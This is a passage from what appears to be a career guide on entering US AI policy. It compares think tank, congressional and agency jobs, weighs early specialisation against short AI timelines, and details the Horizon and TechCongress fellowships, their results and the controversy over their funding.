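80,000 Hours warns newcomers against considering only AI jobs, because many good entry-level jobs have nothing to do with AI. Nobody knows which institutions will matter most in five years, so broad career capital is more likely to be useful than narrow career capital.

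Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who trained as a software engineer and then became a lawyer, thinks instead that people can specialize in one part of AI straight away. In most fields he would tell them to start as generalists, but he thinks AI changes so fast and affects so many areas that specialists will have to keep learning new ones anyway. Many people have opinions about AI in general, so serious work on one neglected question stands out. If no one has studied the question, he says, "whatever you do is better than what existed before".

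The risk of specializing is that the chosen subject stops mattering. Someone who spent 2024 mastering the Biden administration's chip controls saw President Trump roll back the broad ones the next year, but would still have been very useful to a committee preparing for the December 2026 hearings on chip smuggling. Chilson admits that expertise in one area may not transfer to another, but the habit of doing careful work probably does.

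Congressional jobs teach people which committee to approach and what a useful meeting with a staffer looks like. Experts may not know these things, and can lose credibility by wasting a staffer's time.

80,000 Hours and Chilson therefore disagree less than they seem to, because 80,000 Hours is mostly talking about which job to take and Chilson about what to study. A staff assistant could answer phones all day and spend some evenings working out how a state attorney general might enforce a law on AI incident reports. Combining the job with this kind of study would be much easier at a think tank, where research is part of the job. An agency analyst also specialises early, but in a subject the office chooses.

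### If the big decisions come within five years

All this assumes there is time to build a career. Some people expect the most important decisions about AI to be made within three to five years, before AI systems become very powerful. For them, 80,000 Hours recommends jobs that let them work on AI sooner, and short or part-time master's degrees over law degrees and doctorates. It also suggests congressional jobs, because promotion there can be quick.

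Someone who starts in January 2027 would reach the end of that period between 2030 and 2032. 80,000 Hours optimistically estimates that a congressional intern could have an influential policy job by 2029 or 2030, just in time. A student who starts a three-year law degree next autumn would graduate in 2030. A doctorate can take six years or more, so a student who starts one then would probably miss the whole period.

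AI progress in 2026 strengthens the case for hurrying. AI systems became much more capable, and politicians reacted with the frontier AI bills and the push for outside safety auditors. If Congress passes one of the bills in 2027, people starting out now will have contributed little to it.

But this doesn't always favour Congress, because a law would move much of the work to the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act has an 18-month delay, so even if it became law early in 2027, Commerce would still be setting up the new system in the second half of 2028. An analyst who joined in 2027 would have a year or more of experience by then and might have finished probation. For people who expect a law soon, a junior job in the right Commerce office looks better than 80,000 Hours' general advice suggests.

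Short timelines also favour early specialisation. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years, and nobody else had time to catch up. After a serious AI accident, a Senate office might likewise call a research assistant who has spent two years studying how to investigate such accidents, but probably not a generalist of the same age.

Giving up all career capital for speed would still be a mistake. 80,000 Hours thinks investing in some is often worthwhile unless a person is highly confident that AI will match human abilities across the board by about 2027. Some of the quicker choices are also easy to reverse. Someone who skips a master's degree in 2027 to work on AI in a House office can apply in 2030, with a better idea of what to study, if the big decisions are still to come.

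## How fellowships change the choice

A policy fellowship arranges a fixed-term job in a host office, called a placement, and usually pays the salary. This changes the comparison between the three employers because the host gets a worker at little or no cost. A House office with no money for another legislative assistant can still take a fellow. The office also risks little, because a fellow who does poor work takes up only a desk and some of a supervisor's time.

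Fellowships that give employers free labour matter most for people who know the technology but have never worked in policy. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, used to recruit for a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that hiring such people felt very risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

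Fellows also skip the ordinary hiring process, and they often skip front-desk work. TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists on the Hill. According to its *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, fellows report to a senior staffer and may write legislation or prepare hearings. Legislative assistants normally do that work. TechCongress (2026) names five fellows from 2025 who moved into full-time jobs in Congress. Two became legislative assistants in the House, and another became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, with a portfolio that includes AI. These fellows already had work experience or graduate degrees, though, so some might have skipped front-desk work without a fellowship.

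The drawback is that fellowship funding ends. A host that wants to keep a fellow then has to fund the salary itself, and may offer much less. A mid-level Horizon fellow earns $130,000, so staying on as a House legislative assistant at the median salary would mean a pay cut of about $50,000.

### The Horizon Fellowship, step by step

Applicants to the Horizon Fellowship choose a track based on whether they want to work in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort. The process takes most of a year.

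1. Applicants had until 30 August 2026 to answer written questions. The next stages were interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.
2. From January to March 2027, the new fellows train part-time and remotely. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.
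3. In April and May, fellows decide which hosts to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows get more than one offer.
4. Placements usually start in the summer. Horizon pays the salary from then on, and the host directs the work.

Horizon's salary doesn't start until the placement does, so most fellows will need another income until the summer.

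| | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical experience | Under 3 years of full-time work and no PhD | 3 or more years, or a PhD | 12 or more years, with extensive leadership |
| Possible hosts | Think tanks only | All three | All three |
| Length of placement | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Base salary | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |

The call mentions a possible second term. All fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards moving to Washington.

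The second row of the table determines the employer for most new graduates. A 22-year-old can't get a job with a Senate committee through the Horizon Fellowship, however good their application. If Horizon accepts them, it will place them at a think tank.

A six-month junior fellowship can still be a reasonable start. If the $78,000 is an annual rate, a junior fellow earns about $39,000 in six months, far more than most research assistants. 80,000 Hours also recommends junior think tank jobs as preparation for government. But six months is very short, so a junior fellow who joins in July would need to start looking for the next job by about October and might have only one publication by Christmas.

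Horizon's rules on work authorisation are looser than those of many hosts. According to a notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, applicants must be eligible to work in the United States. Most agency jobs require citizenship, so a green card holder will probably find the think tank track easier. There is no security clearance requirement in the 2027 call, but some agency offices will require one.

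The choice of track is also not necessarily final. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellows could spend one year at a think tank and the next in government, or the reverse. Brian O'Neil, who has a master's degree in biological threats, planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, before an executive branch placement, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

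Horizon runs two other programmes that may suit people who don't fit this one. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people in executive branch offices that work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 and up, typically for people with at least two years of relevant work. Applicants must be citizens, and Horizon prefers those who hold or have held a clearance. The Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme for people at any stage, offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000, according to *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2026), a Horizon job advertisement. The programme doesn't include a placement, but a new graduate set on Congress could use it while applying for ordinary jobs there.

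### TechCongress

TechCongress places all its fellows in Congress, so they don't choose between types of employer. It had 16 fellows in 2026 and sends equal numbers to each party. Fellows spend about three weeks learning how Congress works and then interview with offices until they find a match.

The early-career fellowship for 2027 runs from January to October. It pays at an annual rate of $78,000, or about $65,000 over the ten months, according to TechCongress (2026). Senior fellows, who need at least eight years of work or graduate study, serve until December at an annual rate of $100,600.

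The eligibility rules in TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* exclude new graduates with only a bachelor's degree. Early-career applicants need two to six years of experience, and internships don't count, but new master's and PhD graduates can apply. Someone who has just finished a master's in computer science would usually be a junior fellow at Horizon, which doesn't place junior fellows in Congress, but could go straight into a Senate office through TechCongress. Fellows must be US citizens or be covered by DACA, the program for immigrants who arrived as children. They don't need a security clearance, though committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take someone without one.

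TechCongress says fellows rarely get a bill passed during their term, and it judges success more by what they learn.

Both programmes have closed their applications for 2027. TechCongress will reopen in summer 2027 for placements that start in January 2028. If Horizon keeps to the same calendar, its next fellows will start in the summer of 2028. Anyone who expects Congress to act on AI in 2027 would do better to take an ordinary job now than to wait for a fellowship they might not get.

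### Federal entry programmes

The Presidential Management Fellowship no longer exists, though 80,000 Hours still mentions it. It had recruited people with graduate degrees into federal agencies since 1977. OPM's *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) abolished it from 11 August 2025, on President Trump's orders. OPM had already cancelled the announcement of that year's finalists. It gave the remaining fellows, fewer than 650 people, until July 2026 at the latest to convert to other federal jobs or leave.

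OPM argued that agencies could recruit the same people through their other programmes for interns and graduates. They may be able to, but applicants lost a central route that was open to many academic disciplines. The schemes that have grown since then mostly recruit for other skills.

The largest fellowship is the two-year Tech Force. It had about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, writes in *Come for the tool, stay for the network* (2026) that it is also meant for data scientists, AI specialists and product managers. Tech Force is therefore a reasonable option for an AI specialist who wants to move into policy, but not for a historian.

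The US Digital Corps is an older and smaller programme for technologists. Its 2024 cohort had 70 fellows, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, and *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reports on a graduation in July. Applicants should check that it is recruiting again before planning around it.

OPM does want more young people. Kupor says only about 7% of federal employees are under 30, compared with about 22% of workers elsewhere. In August, OPM set a government-wide goal for at least a third of external hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). That should help ordinary applicants a little, but with fewer vacancies, a third may not be many jobs.

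New graduates without technical skills can't go directly into an agency through any fellowship described here. They have to apply for advertised jobs, or work elsewhere for a few years and then apply to Horizon's executive branch track.

### Results and selection effects

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's figures look excellent. As of January 2026, more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022, and another 35 were about to start training in the largest cohort so far. Horizon gave its placement rate as 100%, and as nearly 100% in its call for 2027. In that call, it also says that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government.

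Horizon doesn't break these results down by track in either document. The nearest thing to a breakdown is a count of 15 fellows in congressional offices, from *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a Washington Examiner article critical of Horizon. If that count covers roughly the same period as Horizon's total of 80, fewer than one fellow in five went to Congress.

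None of this shows how much difference the fellowship made. Horizon picks people who do well in interviews and work tests, and many of them would have found policy jobs anyway. Suppose Horizon reports that 32 of the 35 fellows in a cohort (91%) are still in policy two years later. The fellowship added seven people to the field if 25 of those 32 would have got there without it, but 27 if only five would have.

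Horizon also selects for the outcome it reports. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that because Horizon aims to move people into public service permanently, it has to choose fellows who would accept government pay in the long run. This is sensible for a fellowship, but it means a high share of alumni would stay in policy even if the training and placement had no effect.

The best outside evidence is limited. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, found it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. All the fellows interviewed felt Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. They may be right, but people who have just had a good year in Washington aren't neutral judges of what they would have done otherwise. A more convincing study would track how many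 applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in policy.

Figures for each track would have the same problem, and age could also distort comparisons between tracks. All the junior fellows go to think tanks, so if think tank fellows left policy more often, that might only be because younger people change their minds more.

About a third of TechCongress's fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy. Of more than 130 fellows so far, 35 have become full-time congressional staff. By Horizon's measure, roughly two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows would count as working in policy or government, compared with over 90% of Horizon's. An applicant can't infer from this that Horizon would do more for their own career, because TechCongress wants to train people who will move between government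 and the technology industry and therefore has less reason to turn away an engineer who plans to go back.

The figures indicate that people who get into either programme almost always find a host, so an applicant with an offer can be fairly confident of a placement.

### The dispute over who pays

A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in government offices, and critics object to some of the donors who fund them. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Open Philanthropy worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon fellows were working for three senators leading on AI legislation and a fourth who wanted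 the government to license advanced AI.

The critics Politico cited made different complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw Congress's attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy, and that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws that might benefit their backers.

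POGO was worried about fellowships before anyone was discussing Horizon. Stretton told a House committee that ethics rules bar fellows from work related to their sponsor's interests, but that Congress enforces those rules badly (*POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*). About 14% of 442 reports that Senate fellows filed between 2016 and 2018 didn't name the source of the fellow's pay, and the House kept no records on fellows. Stretton wanted Congress to keep the programmes but improve disclosure and enforcement.

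Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and lets the host choose the fellow's work. It also refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said that applicants didn't need any particular worldview.

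Whether a fellow has a conflict of interest depends largely on what counts as the sponsor's interest. Stretton testified about a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories who worked for the Senate energy committee, which oversees policy on such laboratories. That is a fairly clear conflict, at least in appearance. Open Philanthropy's interest was mostly an opinion about AI, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic investment to philanthropy. If a donor's opinions were enough to disqualify a fellow, most privately funded AI fellows would have to avoid working on AI, and offices would lose the expertise they brought the fellows in for.

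Horizon's reply is therefore fairly convincing about individual fellows, who answer to their hosts. It is less convincing about the programme's overall influence, because a donor can have influence without telling anyone what to write if its funding affects which experts Congress gets for free.

The dispute can affect fellows in either party's offices. Democratic offices close to civil rights groups may share Raji's worry. The conservative Washington Examiner has linked Horizon to support for chip export controls and to effective altruism, a movement with many members who fear an AI catastrophe. It noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing a bill on chip sales, though it didn't establish that the fellow worked on the bill.

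So far this doesn't seem to have stopped many offices from taking fellows. By the Examiner's own count, nine fellows are in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The count leaves out any offices that turned fellows away, but it suggests there is no serious stigma in either party. The next employer will probably infer more about a person's politics from a year with a Republican senator than from Horizon's name.

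Fellows can still expect journalists to ask who pays them, and should know the answer beforehand. POGO set a useful standard with its own former fellowship. It published each fellow's stipend, barred fellows from work that would benefit POGO, and limited its contact with them to employment matters. An applicant could ask Horizon or TechCongress how close they come to meeting that standard.
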